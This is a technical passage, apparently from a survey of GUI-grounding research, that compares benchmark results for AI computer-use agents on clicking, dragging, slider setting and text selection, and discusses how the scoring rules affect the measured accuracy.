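Suppose the target is at (600, 400) on the 1024 by 768 screen. The correct answer on the grid is (586, 521). If the scoring program reads those numbers as pixels, the click is 14 pixels too far left and 121 pixels too low. The horizontal error is small because 1,000 and 1,024 are nearly equal, but the vertical error grows to more than 200 pixels near the bottom of the screen. Grid and pixel coordinates are almost the same near the top left corner, which could explain why Gemini hit any targets.

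Gemini's answers followed Google's coordinate convention. Google's *Computer Use* documentation explains that its computer-use model returns values from 0 to 999 whatever the image size, and includes code to convert them. Orgo, a service that provides computers for agents to operate, describes the same grid for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models.

Sacco and colleagues kept the unconverted answers for their official ranking because they held that an agent's output should be ready to carry out. This fairly tests whether a model follows the instruction to use pixels, but it is a misleading measure of grounding, because a developer who builds an agent on Gemini would include the conversion. Other benchmarks, including GUI-Primitives and *MedSPOT* (2026), a test on clinical software, convert each model's answers before scoring.

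PointerBench tested each specialist with its own usual prompt and coordinate frame, but used a common prompt for the general models. Qwen3-VL-32B, tested with its usual prompt and frame, averaged 50.7% without MVP, while the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, tested with the common prompt, averaged 2.1%. The larger model is very unlikely to be that much worse at finding things on a screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.2%, below the 0.3% that a program would get by clicking the centre of every screenshot. Scores this low mostly reflect how a model writes its answers, so they don't show whether it can find a word or a letter.

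## Dragging, sliders and exact values

Selecting a phrase with the mouse requires two accurate positions, one where the agent presses the button and one where it releases it, while PointerBench's caret items require only one. An error at either end selects the wrong text. Claude Fable 5 placed the caret correctly in 64.7% of PointerBench's items. Squaring that rate, as with UI-Vision's drags, suggests it would select the right text about 42% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because the two ends of a phrase are often both easy or both hard to hit.

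Sometimes nothing on the screen marks where a drag should end. The instruction "Set the volume to 42" specifies a slider and a number, but the agent has to work out where on the track 42 lies.

### Calculating where to let go

Suppose a slider's track starts at x₀ and is L pixels long, and its values run evenly from v_min to v_max. To set the value v, the centre of the handle has to end up at:

x = x₀ + L × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

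For a volume slider that starts at x = 600, is 200 pixels long and runs from 0 to 100, the position for 42 is 600 + 200 × 0.42 = 684. If the slider moves in fixed steps and rounds to the nearest one, the error it allows on either side is:

allowed error = L × step / (2 × (v_max − v_min))

With steps of 1, that is 1 pixel. An agent clicking the middle of the 88-pixel "Save" button can be off by 44.

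Shorter tracks are harder. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin et al., 2026) describes a task with a bar about 100 pixels long for values from 0 to 100%, which leaves a margin of half a pixel on either side of the target value. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, about half of those values fall between the positions a model can give on a 0-to-1000 grid.

An error at the start of a drag can also carry over to the end, because in many sliders the handle moves exactly as far as the pointer does. If the agent grabs the volume handle 4 pixels to the right of its centre and lets go at 684, the centre stops at 680 and the volume is 40.

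People rarely do this arithmetic. They watch the number change and stop at 42. A model can't do that if it has to give the start and end positions of the drag from one screenshot. An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by pressing arrow keys or typing the value into a box, but most tests of dragging don't count that as correct.

### Selecting text: ScreenDrag

*Beyond Clicking* (Liao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests text selection with ScreenDrag, a set of 5,333 items from 110 documents in Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. The screenshots show the page alone, the whole program window or the full desktop. The text to be selected ranges from a few words to several paragraphs, and the instructions identify it by its wording, position, meaning or appearance. Some instructions mention dragging, while others only imply it, as in "copy the sentence in red".

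The test has three measures:

- **Whether the model drags at all.** A click alone does not count.
- **Distance in words.** This is the average error at the two ends. If the right selection runs from word 12 to word 20 and the model selects words 12 to 26, the errors are 0 and 6, so the distance is 3.
- **Exact selection.** Both ends must be at the right words, and each must normally be less than 3 pixels from a reference point at the edge of the word, halfway up.

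The 3-pixel rule has an exception for text snapping. When someone drags past the end of a line into the margin, the program extends the selection only to the last letter. The scoring therefore accepts an overshoot at the start or end of a line if the program would still select the right text.

Liao and colleagues calculated the distance and exact-selection scores only from items where the model dragged. The last column below is the exact-selection score multiplied by the drag rate, which gives the share of all items the model got right.

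| Model | Dragged | Distance in words | Exact, when it dragged | Exact, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.8% | 24.4 | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| JEDI-7B | 77.5% | 15.4 | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| JEDI-3B | 94.1% | 13.4 | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 84.6% | 14.7 | 20.0% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI's agent | 85.7% | 10.5 | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| Anthropic's agent | 47.4% | 10.1 | 16.0% | 7.6% |
| Anthropic's agent, with a hint to drag | 96.9% | 9.2 | 16.1% | 15.6% |
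| GUI-Drag-7B | 100.0% | 6.4 | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| GUI-Drag-3B | 100.0% | 7.0 | 38.1% | 38.1% |

The published averages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents appear to be swapped, and the table corrects this. The original gives Anthropic's agent an average of 18.1%, which can't be right because its two scores were 17.0% on isolated text and 12.6% on text packed among other text.

Many models clicked when they should have dragged, sometimes when the instruction explicitly asked for a drag. OpenAI's agent failed to drag on 14% of the items, and still failed on 8% with a hint in its system prompt. The hint helped Anthropic's agent much more, doubling the share of items it got right while barely changing its precision. Without the hint, then, the agent had missed about as many items by choosing the wrong action as it had got right.

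Some of these clicks may have been sensible. On three OSWorld text-selection tasks, Liao and colleagues saw both companies' agents triple-click or quadruple-click to select a sentence or paragraph. Each agent completed two of the three tasks. ScreenDrag counts such a click as a failure to drag, even if it would have selected the right text.

All the models had more trouble with crowded text. UI-TARS-1.5-7B selected 23.6% of isolated passages exactly, but only 9.4% of those surrounded by other text. It also did better on whole paragraphs (35.9%) than on sentences (15.3%). Paragraphs usually begin and end at the edge of a line, where the selection snaps to the text even if the cursor overshoots, while many sentences begin and end mid-line.

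The 3-pixel rule probably makes the scores too low. It measures distance in every direction, so it can reject a drag that starts 5 pixels too high but on the right line, even though a text editor would select the same words. In the opening example, a click anywhere in an area of about 160 square pixels puts the caret in the right gap, but a circle with a 3-pixel radius covers only about 28 square pixels. Liao and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting 100 examples, as a compromise between accepting bad drags and rejecting good ones.

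### What 161,000 training examples changed

The two GUI-Drag models are versions of JEDI that Liao and colleagues trained further on 161,000 examples of text selection. To make the examples, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote an instruction for a screenshot and copied the text to select. Text-recognition software located each word, then o4-mini picked the first and last words of the selection and checked the marked result. People inspected about 5% of the data.

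When the models dragged, the training raised the share of selections that were exact from 16.3% to 38.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.3% to 33.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. To preserve the models' clicking ability, the team mixed in 10% of JEDI's original training data. Scores on ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G changed by no more than 2 points.

Part of the gain could come from learning the test's conventions. The models were trained to start a drag at the middle of one word's left edge and end it at the middle of another's right edge, the points the 3-pixel rule counts as correct. Other models might lose points by dragging slightly higher or lower. But the average distance in words, which doesn't depend on the 3-pixel rule, also fell, from 13.4 to 7.0 for the smaller model. The trained models were clearly better at finding the right words, even if the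 exact-selection scores overstate their lead.

### Four kinds of drag: DragOn

*DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) is a broader test that covers text highlighting, spreadsheet cell selection, resizing or rotating objects on slides, and sliders. Researchers at H Company, which develops computer-use agents, released it in June 2026. Its private test set has 250 items of each kind.

The team took the correct positions from the renderer, the software that turns a file into pixels. This avoids the mistakes text-recognition software can make.

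- **Text:** The team converted Wikipedia articles to PDF, a format that records where each piece of text sits on the page. This makes it possible to ask for single letters, as in an instruction to highlight "cem" inside "December".
- **Cells:** A program filled spreadsheet cells with distinctive colours, found those colours in a screenshot, then restored the original design and took the final picture.
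- **Slides:** PowerPoint files store the position and size of every object, so the team only had to convert these to pixels.
- **Sliders:** The team generated web pages with known track lengths and values, and calculated where each handle should go.

A model receives one screenshot and returns the start and end points of the drag. When the drag selects text or cells, either point can come first, since dragging backwards selects the same thing.

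| Model | Text | Cells | Sliders | Resizing and rotation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B | 33.2% | 13.2% | 62.8% | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.6% | 37.2% | 57.2% | 8.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2% | 28.0% | 45.6% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Holo3-35B | 20.8% | 34.4% | 14.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.4% | 16.4% | 39.6% | 13.6% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

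No general model reached 30%. The fine-tuned model started as Qwen3.5-35B, which scored 2.3% before training on DragOn's examples raised its score by 33 points. Holo3-35B, H Company's own computer-use model, has the same architecture and scored 23.2%.

The fine-tuned model leads Opus 4.7 by 7.6 points overall, which is more than the margin of error of about 4 points, but its lead on sliders is small enough to be chance. It was far behind Opus 4.7 on cells even though DragOn has almost a million training tasks of that kind, so training on drags evidently doesn't help equally with every kind of drag.

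The text scores may be low partly because the model has to get two positions right. GPT-5.4's 9.2% is about what a model would score if it got each position right 30% of the time.

A coordinate error may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.0% on both text and cells but 26.0% on sliders and 16.8% on slides. The text and cell images have about 2 megapixels and the others about 1 megapixel or less, so Anthropic's service may have shrunk only the larger ones. The same problem could have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on GUI-Primitives. The testers also ran both Claude models without extended reasoning, though it might have helped them calculate an endpoint.

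### Did strict scoring lower the DragOn scores?

DragOn accepts a drag only if it ends inside one small area, which for sliders is a box 10 pixels wide and 10 pixels high. On the 200-pixel volume slider, the box would accept any value from 39.5 to 44.5 when the target is 42, which is fairly generous. The box can be too strict vertically, because most horizontal sliders ignore vertical movement once the user has grabbed the handle.

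The rule for resizing is stricter, with an accepted box only 5% as wide and 5% as high as the object. For a banner 600 pixels wide and 40 high, the box is 30 by 2 pixels. If the agent has to widen the banner by dragging its right edge, only the horizontal position affects the result, but a drag that ends 3 pixels too low still fails. Rotation has the same problem. Every point on a line from the object's centre gives the same angle, but DragOn accepts only the area around one of those points.

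Bout and colleagues acknowledge this and call both ways of scoring defensible. They also rescored the slide items with a larger accepted area, 10% or 15% of the slide's width and height. At 15%, the area is about 192 by 108 pixels on a typical slide.

| Model | Standard rule | 10% rule | 15% rule | Share of misses that became correct at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B | 32.0% | 46.8% | 57.2% | 37% |
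| Holo3-35B | 23.2% | 30.0% | 36.4% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 23.2% | 26.4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.8% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 8% |

Strict scoring lowers the scores but explains few of the general models' failures. Bout and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining resizing errors are small offsets. That may be nearly true of their fine-tuned model, but Opus 4.7 still failed on 84% of the items under the loosest scoring rule. That rule is more lenient only about where the drag ends, so a model that grabs the wrong handle still fails.

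The larger areas also exclude some correct answers. If an agent drags the banner's right edge to the correct width but lets go 200 pixels lower, it still gets no credit. Checking the object's final size or angle would show whether the drag worked, but Bout and colleagues don't report such a test. The fine-tuned model also has an advantage here, because its training examples all used the same single endpoint as the test.

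None of this affects text highlighting, where a selection really does have two specific ends. General models did poorly there as well.

### Finding a control and hitting the part that works: FineState-Bench

A model can find a slider and still press the wrong part of it. In *FineState-Bench*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate this error from failing to find the control at all. Their 2,209 items come from desktop, web and mobile screens and cover 23 kinds of control, including sliders, switches and date pickers. Each item has an exact target state, such as a volume of 77.7%.

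The model gives one position for the control and another for the action that should produce the target state. For a drag, the second position is where the agent lets go. The benchmark then checks whether the model found the control, hit the working part (such as a slider's handle), and reached the exact state.

| Model | Found the control | Hit the working part | Reached the exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
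| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

UGround-7B, a specialist grounder, did best of the eight models and reached the exact state 22.8% of the time. Most of its failures came earlier, since it found the control in about half of the items and hit its working part in fewer than a quarter. These figures are averages over the three platforms.

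The last two columns are identical for six of the eight models and within half a point for the others. Ji and colleagues infer that a model usually reaches the right state once it hits the working part. But nothing moves in a static screenshot, so the final state must be inferred from annotated boxes. When a slider goes from 45% to 78%, its handle moves, so one position shouldn't hit both the old handle and the new one. The matching scores suggest that the last two checks measured nearly the same thing. The test is therefore better evidence of whether models can find controls and their working parts than of whether they can set exact values.

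The results for individual controls point the same way but need caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 80.0% of steppers (plus and minus buttons) and hit the working part of 70.0%. For sliders, the figures were 54.7% and 11.6%. Seven kinds of control, including date pickers and drop-down lists, have scores of exactly zero for every model on both measures. These results may be missing or faulty, since it seems unlikely that no model ever found a drop-down list. The working parts are also hard to mark consistently. When two annotators drew boxes around the same ones, the median overlap (IoU) was 68%.

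Ji and colleagues then gave the models a location hint. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, or GPT-4o, drew a box around the place to act. On average, the hint raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate by 14.9 points, from 10.0% to about 25%. A written description of the target added almost nothing by itself.

The team takes the gain as evidence that models fail mainly because they can't locate the right place. But Gemini gained about 14 points even from hints drawn by another copy of itself, and GPT-4o's hints raised Gemini to 25.8% although GPT-4o scored only 4.3% on its own. Both models could apparently locate many of the places when asked for a box. The hints may also have helped by showing Gemini what kind of coordinates to return. Its score on desktop screens rose from 0.7% to 15.4% with its own hints, and the starting score was so low that Gemini may have been answering in the wrong coordinate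 frame.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability. A static screenshot also can't show whether an agent would notice a wrong value and correct it.

### When the agent can see the result

ComponentBench tests this on working web pages, with 2,910 short tasks covering 97 kinds of interface component. An agent gets up to 20 steps per task. In the coordinate-only version, it sees a new screenshot after each action, so it can correct a slider that stopped at the wrong value.

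Even controls that people operate in one or two steps were among the hardest for the agents. The success rates below are averages over six models and four ways of controlling the page, some of which give the agent more than a screenshot.

| Component | Agents' success rate | Steps a person needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Divider between two panes | 38.3% | 1.3 |
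| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Draggable meter | 46.5% | 1.6 |
| Moving items between lists | 56.9% | 1.7 |

The score for table columns is surprising because the leading models on PointerBench hit over 90% of spreadsheet borders and handles. ComponentBench used older models, which may explain some of the difference. But the agent also has to work out where to let go after it hits the border.

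In the task with the 100-pixel bar, GPT-5.4 mini had to set a server's load to 42%. It grabbed the correct bar and moved it from 15% to 28%, but kept misjudging how far to drag and ran out of steps. A drag can also start in the wrong place. GPT-5 mini had to move "Editor" to another list but grabbed the row above, "Admin". It later moved "Editor" but never put "Admin" back.

Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failures by cause. In the largest group, 20.2%, the agent had the right control but couldn't set its value. Only 4.3% were failures to carry out a drag. The sorting program put slider failures in the first group by default and moved them only if the record of the attempt pointed to another cause, so the 20.2% may be too high. The testing software also didn't show a mouse pointer, which would have made it harder for agents to judge their own movements.

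### Looking during the drag

ComponentBench's agents see the result of a drag only after letting go. *ShowUI-π* (Hu, Lin and Shou, 2025) trains a small model, with 450 million parameters, to drag through a series of small pointer movements instead of naming two endpoints, and to look at the screen again along the way.

ShowUI-π completed 27.0% of the 505 tasks in a different benchmark that is also called ScreenDrag. Google's Gemini 2.5 computer-use model, the best of the other models tested, completed 22.2%.

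| Task | ShowUI-π | Gemini 2.5 computer use | OpenCUA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving files | 13.1% | 86.1% | 99.0% |
| PowerPoint objects | 22.9% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| Premiere Pro clips and effects | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Captchas | 55.9% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Handwriting | 34.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ShowUI-π's lead comes mainly from captchas and handwriting. Continuous movement has a clear advantage in handwriting because writing a word requires a curved path that two endpoints can't describe. But some of the other models' zero scores had other causes. Gemini always called the wrong tool on the handwriting tasks, and OpenAI's Operator refused to solve captchas. ShowUI-π was far worse at moving files, where only the start and end points matter, than models that specify only those points.

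The test conditions also favoured ShowUI-π. Hu and colleagues had trained it on 20,000 drags from the same five areas, and they limited the other models to three steps. The test software matched each movement to the nearest frame of a recorded drag instead of running the real program, so a different path that would have worked in the real program could fail.

More recent general models can do simple drags reliably. In *Learn from Move*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to drag a shape into the matching outline. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded in all 150 attempts. The shape and outline are both visible, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything.

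In another version, the pointer stays at the centre of the screen while the view moves around it, as in some video games. The held shape also moves more or less than the agent commands, by a ratio that changes between attempts, so the agent has to make a trial movement and see how far the shape goes.

| Model | Ordinary drag | Drag with a hidden ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 4.7% |
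| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Part of this fall may be due to the unfamiliar moving view rather than the hidden ratio. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra about the view and advised it to explore first, its score on 50 of the tasks rose from 2% to 22%.

The team also trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same tasks. One version had to give a whole drag as a single action, and scored 100% on the ordinary task but 0% with the hidden ratio. Another could press the button, move, look at the screen and move again before letting go. It scored 96.0% on the ordinary task and 41.3% with the hidden ratio, and further training by trial and error raised the hidden-ratio score to 92.0%.

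Seeing the screen during a drag made little difference when both ends of the drag were visible, but was essential when the agent had to discover how the control responded. Most sliders fall between these two cases. The handle is visible and the response is regular, but the agent may not know exactly how many pixels make up one unit. It could avoid most of the calculation by holding the mouse button, checking the value and adjusting before letting go, much as a person does.

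## When a click outside the target box is still correct

Point-in-box scoring sometimes rejects a click that works, such as one on the label beside a checkbox. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by carrying out models' clicks on working websites and grading them by their results.

### Grading a click by its outcome

Let s be the state of the interface, p a point on the screen and o(s, p) the outcome of clicking p in that state. For a target box b, the target outcome o_b is the most common outcome of clicks inside the box, leaving out clicks that do nothing. The outcome at the box's centre breaks ties. The set of correct points is:

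E(s, b) = { p : o(s, p) = o_b }

A click is outcome-correct if it lands on any point that produces the intended result. Point-in-box scoring tests only whether the click lands inside the target box, so it rejects working clicks outside the box and accepts clicks on any part of the box that does nothing.

To find the outcomes, the team wrote a program, which they call a probe, that operates a web browser. It tests each point in five steps:

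1. It moves the pointer to the point, waits 120 milliseconds and records the page. Any highlighting that appears under the pointer is already in this record, so it won't count as a result of the click.
2. It clicks. If the click would open another page or change data on the server, the probe notes the request and blocks it, so the site stays the same for the next test.
3. It waits up to 1.75 seconds for the page to settle and records it again.
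4. It stores the first result that applies: a move to another page, a new window, a request to change data, a dialog, a visible change or no effect.
5. If the click had any effect, it reloads the page.

The stored result includes details such as the address a link leads to, so two links have the same outcome if and only if they lead to the same page.

The team examined 30 targets where the probe had found a mismatch between the box and the working area, and 28 of the mismatches were real. In one of the two mistakes, the "Delete" links for three different labels opened the same confirmation dialog, so the probe treated them as equivalent even though they would delete different things.

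### Results on two working websites

Yuan and colleagues ran their own copies of Gitea, a site for hosting code, and Oscar, an online shop. The target box differed from the area where a click worked for 17.7% of 4,970 targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar. This was usually because another element did the same thing, as when a product's photo and its title both open the product page in the shop.

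The team then carried out the clicks of three strong open models.

| Model | Site | Point-in-box accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Rejected clicks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | Gitea | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
| GTA1-7B | Gitea | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gitea | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | Oscar | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| GTA1-7B | Oscar | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
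| Qwen3-VL-8B | Oscar | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

About one in five rejected clicks on Gitea and one in three on Oscar had the intended outcome, and accuracy rose by about two points on both sites.

On Gitea, nearly all of the gain came from 193 of the 3,586 items, where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing. For example, a list of code changes repeats the author's name in every row, and each copy opens the same profile. An instruction to click the link with that name doesn't specify which copy the annotator boxed. On these items, the models scored 28 to 35% under the box rule and 91 to 100% by outcome.

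Such instructions might exaggerate the problem, because the team generated them from a template that names the target's text. To check, the team had a language model rewrite every instruction as a task that a user might give. For example, "Click the link '1.25.0'" became "Go to the admin configuration ...". On the rewritten tasks, 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar still worked, so most of the effect remained. The rewritten tasks were harder, and accuracy under the box rule was 10 to 16 points lower. Judging by a sample of 100, about a tenth of the rewrites were faulty.

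### The audit of ScreenSpot-v2

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of screenshots, so the team couldn't carry out the clicks and judged them by eye. They collected the clicks that 11 models had placed outside the target box, merged nearly identical clicks on the same item, and judged a random 360 without seeing which model had made them. Two independent reviewers judged 60 of the same clicks and agreed with the team on at least 95%.

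| Screenshots | Clicks judged | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, leaving out unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 145 | 20 | 119 | 6 | 14.4% |
| Mobile | 104 | 1 | 97 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Desktop | 111 | 1 | 105 | 5 | 0.9% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers build interfaces. Web pages often offer several ways to perform the same action, while a control in a desktop or mobile program usually has only one clickable area. The desktop figure is based on a single click, and its 95% interval extends up to 5.2%.

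The team argues that the scoring rule is incomplete and that the boxes are not wrong. This argument fits the 13 correct clicks that landed on a duplicate link or a label. The other nine landed on a part of the target that the box left out, so a larger box would have solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues audited a sample of ScreenSpot-v2 and found badly placed boxes in 9.2% of the items and instructions that matched several elements in only 0.8%.

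Wang and Huang describe a model that clicked a radio button's label and scored zero, and they point out that a screenshot can't show whether the click would have worked. In an example from the *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), the model was told to use a "keyword" field and clicked the word "keyword" instead of the white input box beside it. On a web page, such a click works only if the page's code links the label to the field.

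Stronger models had a higher share of rejected clicks that were actually right. The share was 20.6% for clicks made by at least one of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 2.9% for clicks made only by the 3-billion-parameter models. This is partly because stronger models make fewer real mistakes, so harmless misses make up more of their rejected clicks. Correcting for this raises accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for GTA1-7B, but by only 0.6 for UI-Venus-1.5-8B, the best of the 11 models, and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest.

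### ConClick's lower estimate

*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another October 2026 study, estimated that at most 6% of clicks on the wrong element are valid alternatives. The researchers ran ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five datasets and used detection software to find the elements on each screen. Depending on the dataset, a typical model's wrong clicks hit another element 74 to 89% of the time, compared with 23 to 39% for random clicks. When at least two models missed the same target, at least two of them chose the same wrong element 55 to 79% of the time.

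Such agreement could mean that the models had found a second correct answer. To check, the team gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 500 of these cases, with a green box around the annotated target and a red box around the clicked element. In 94% of them, Gemini judged that only the annotated target fitted the instruction. The remaining 6% includes annotation errors and cases where neither element fitted, so valid alternatives could make up less than 6%.

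Differences in the data probably explain much of the gap between this figure and the higher website figures. Three of the five datasets (ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-Vision and OSWorld-G) contain only desktop software, where the ScreenSpot-v2 audit found very few harmless misses. Li and colleagues also had reviewers fix ambiguous instructions in ScreenSpot-Pro until each had only one target. Across all platforms, the ScreenSpot-v2 audit found that 6.4% of rejected clicks were correct, which is close to ConClick's limit.

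The methods differ too. ConClick's sample covers only clicks on another detected element, so it could leave out clicks on an unboxed part of the target. Gemini worked from screenshots, which don't show where links lead, while the probe could detect that two links opened the same page. The colours may also have favoured the annotated target, since green often marks a right answer. Two people reviewed a separate sample of 100 clicks, but only to check whether each had really missed the target.

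Even if few of these clicks are harmless, their consequences can differ greatly. An agent that clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details" may make a payment, while a click on the background usually does nothing. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this difference. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% against 49.7%) but also clicked a wrong element more often (38.2% of all items against 33.0%). Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting clicks on wrong elements separately.

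### When a click inside the box fails

A target box can include space that doesn't respond to clicks. On Gitea, at least a tenth of the box was unresponsive for 2.6% of the working targets. Another 103 elements didn't respond at all, and Yuan and colleagues left them out of the scores.

A control may also be visible but temporarily unusable. A data-filtering prompt from *ScaleCUA* (2025) lists several causes: something may cover the control, it may belong to a background window, or its content may have failed to load.

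For the three strong models, clicks inside the box rarely failed to produce the expected outcome. This happened on roughly 1 to 2% of all items. The rate was about the same when the team clicked the exact centre of every box (1.9% on Gitea and 1.3% on Oscar), so many of these failures probably came from small changes in the page between tests, not from models hitting dead space. The failures also reduce the measured benefit of outcome grading. For UI-Venus-1.5-8B on Gitea, clicks outside the box that worked added 3.6 points, but clicks inside it that failed reduced the net gain to 2.0.

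The ScreenSpot-v2 audit covered only rejected clicks, so its corrections can only raise a score. If some boxes are too large, the benchmark also accepts clicks that would fail, and the true correction is smaller.

### Training on outcomes

*GUI-Libra* argues that rewarding only clicks inside the target box during training can penalize valid alternatives and hold back learning, but it studied this mainly in multi-step tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested this claim on single clicks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,589 Gitea items, 313 of which had at least one equivalent element. One version of the reward accepted only clicks in the annotated box, and the other also accepted clicks in the boxes of equivalent elements.

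The corrected reward made no consistent difference. Averaged over three training runs, the two versions scored within a quarter of a point of each other on all four tests: new Gitea pages, Oscar, ScreenSpot-v2 and Mind2Web.

The better reward had little room to improve results, because the model already reached the right outcome 92% of the time before training on 96 new Gitea items with interchangeable copies. Every trained version reached it 100% of the time, even those trained on the box rule, which rarely clicked the copy with the box. Penalties for choosing the "wrong" copy apparently cancelled out, because the box could be on any copy. The better reward might still help with a larger model or longer training.

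### Seed and sampling noise

The same experiment shows that chance differences between training runs can look like progress. A seed is the number that sets a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. The corrected reward led by 1.4 points on ScreenSpot-v2 with one seed and trailed by 1.4 with another. Both differences were statistically significant because the test accounted for chance in the choice of test items but not in the training.

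| Source of error on ScreenSpot-v2 | Size | Do more training runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, box reward | up to 1.3 points | Yes |
| Different seeds, corrected reward | up to 2.6 points | Yes |
| Choice of test items, when comparing two strong models | about ±1.3 to 1.5 points | No, but more test items do |
| Correct clicks that the box rule rejects | 0.2 to 1.8 points | No |

All four are about as large as the 1.15-point median gap between a new model and the best earlier one. None of the 29 papers the team reviewed reports how much its ScreenSpot-v2 score varies between runs.

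Seed noise isn't always this large. *WinDOM* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model with three different seeds gave scores within 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.4 on OSWorld-G. Running one finished model three times gave identical scores, so all of that variation came from training. Neither study measured seed noise by category, but the 19-to-28-point gaps between text matching and fine-grained manipulation on OSWorld-G are far larger than these overall differences.

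### Effect on the gap between text and fine manipulation

Outcome grading would probably raise scores on named text more than on fine-grained manipulation. This is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues did not test fine manipulation. The harmless misses they found were mostly on duplicate links and labels, whereas a caret in the middle of a line has only one correct position.

The effect on OSWorld-G is probably small, because its screenshots come from desktop software. JEDI-7B missed about 91 of the 268 text-matching examples. If 0.9% of those misses were harmless, as in the desktop part of the audit, its text score would rise by 0.3 points. At the web rate of 14.4%, the score would rise by 4.9 points. Its 19-point lead over fine manipulation would then grow to about 24 if the fine-manipulation score stayed the same. OSWorld-G includes some web pages in Chrome, so the true figure may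 be between the two.

Outcome grading would also credit some fine-grained actions, such as slider drags that set the right value but end slightly above or below the target box. Liao and colleagues already make one such allowance, for text snapping. If the boxes in other tests are too tight, outcome grading could raise some fine-manipulation scores more than text scores.

PointerBench's caret items could help settle the question, but Sacco and colleagues score them with the box rule. The existing probe wouldn't work for carets either, because it treats all clicks that activate a text field as the same outcome, so a click in the wrong word would pass. It would have to record which two characters the caret landed between.

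## Why named text is easier to hit

Scoring faults can widen or narrow the gaps between kinds of target, but they are too small to cause them. Models hit labelled controls more often than icons, named targets more often than the same targets described by position, and whole words more often than single letters or carets. Researchers have proposed five main causes, which overlap, and none explains all three gaps.

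| Possible cause | Gap it could explain | Evidence on screens |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the target share wording | Named over spatial, and labels over icons | The effect is measured, but the mechanism is conjecture |
| The model receives too little visual detail | Words over carets, and large targets over small ones | Strong for very large screens, weaker for ordinary ones |
| The model writes coordinates as text | Large targets over small ones | Measured, but well-trained models largely overcome it |
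| Training data has few boxes for words and letters | Words over carets | Measured for text selection in small models |
| Position signals inside the model are weak | Named over spatial | Conjecture, with no direct test on screens |

### Shared wording

If the instruction is to click "Save" and the screen contains the word "Save", the model only has to find a match. An instruction to click "the button left of 'Cancel'" doesn't include the target's label. On GUI-Perturbed, accuracy on the same targets was 27 to 56 points lower when the instruction used a landmark instead of a name. The effect of wording is well established, but why matching is so easy for the model is less certain.

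Studies of how models read text in images suggest that attention heads may help them find named text. Attention heads are components of a language model that each draw more information from some words or image regions than from others. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identified heads that focus on the relevant text in an image while the model answers a question about it. Changing how strongly these heads focus on each region could improve the answers.

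That paper proposed that the reading heads are distinct from the heads that copy words from a written prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that the two groups overlap in Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. Training a model to transcribe text mostly changed the strength of heads it already had.

If models find text in an image with the same machinery that copies words from a prompt, a quoted label would have an advantage. This is still conjecture, because these studies examined reading, not clicking. Grounding reverses reading by going from a word to a place in the image, and models are much better at recognizing text than at locating it. OCR heads may also process icons, since *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) used them in four models to describe image regions that contain no text.

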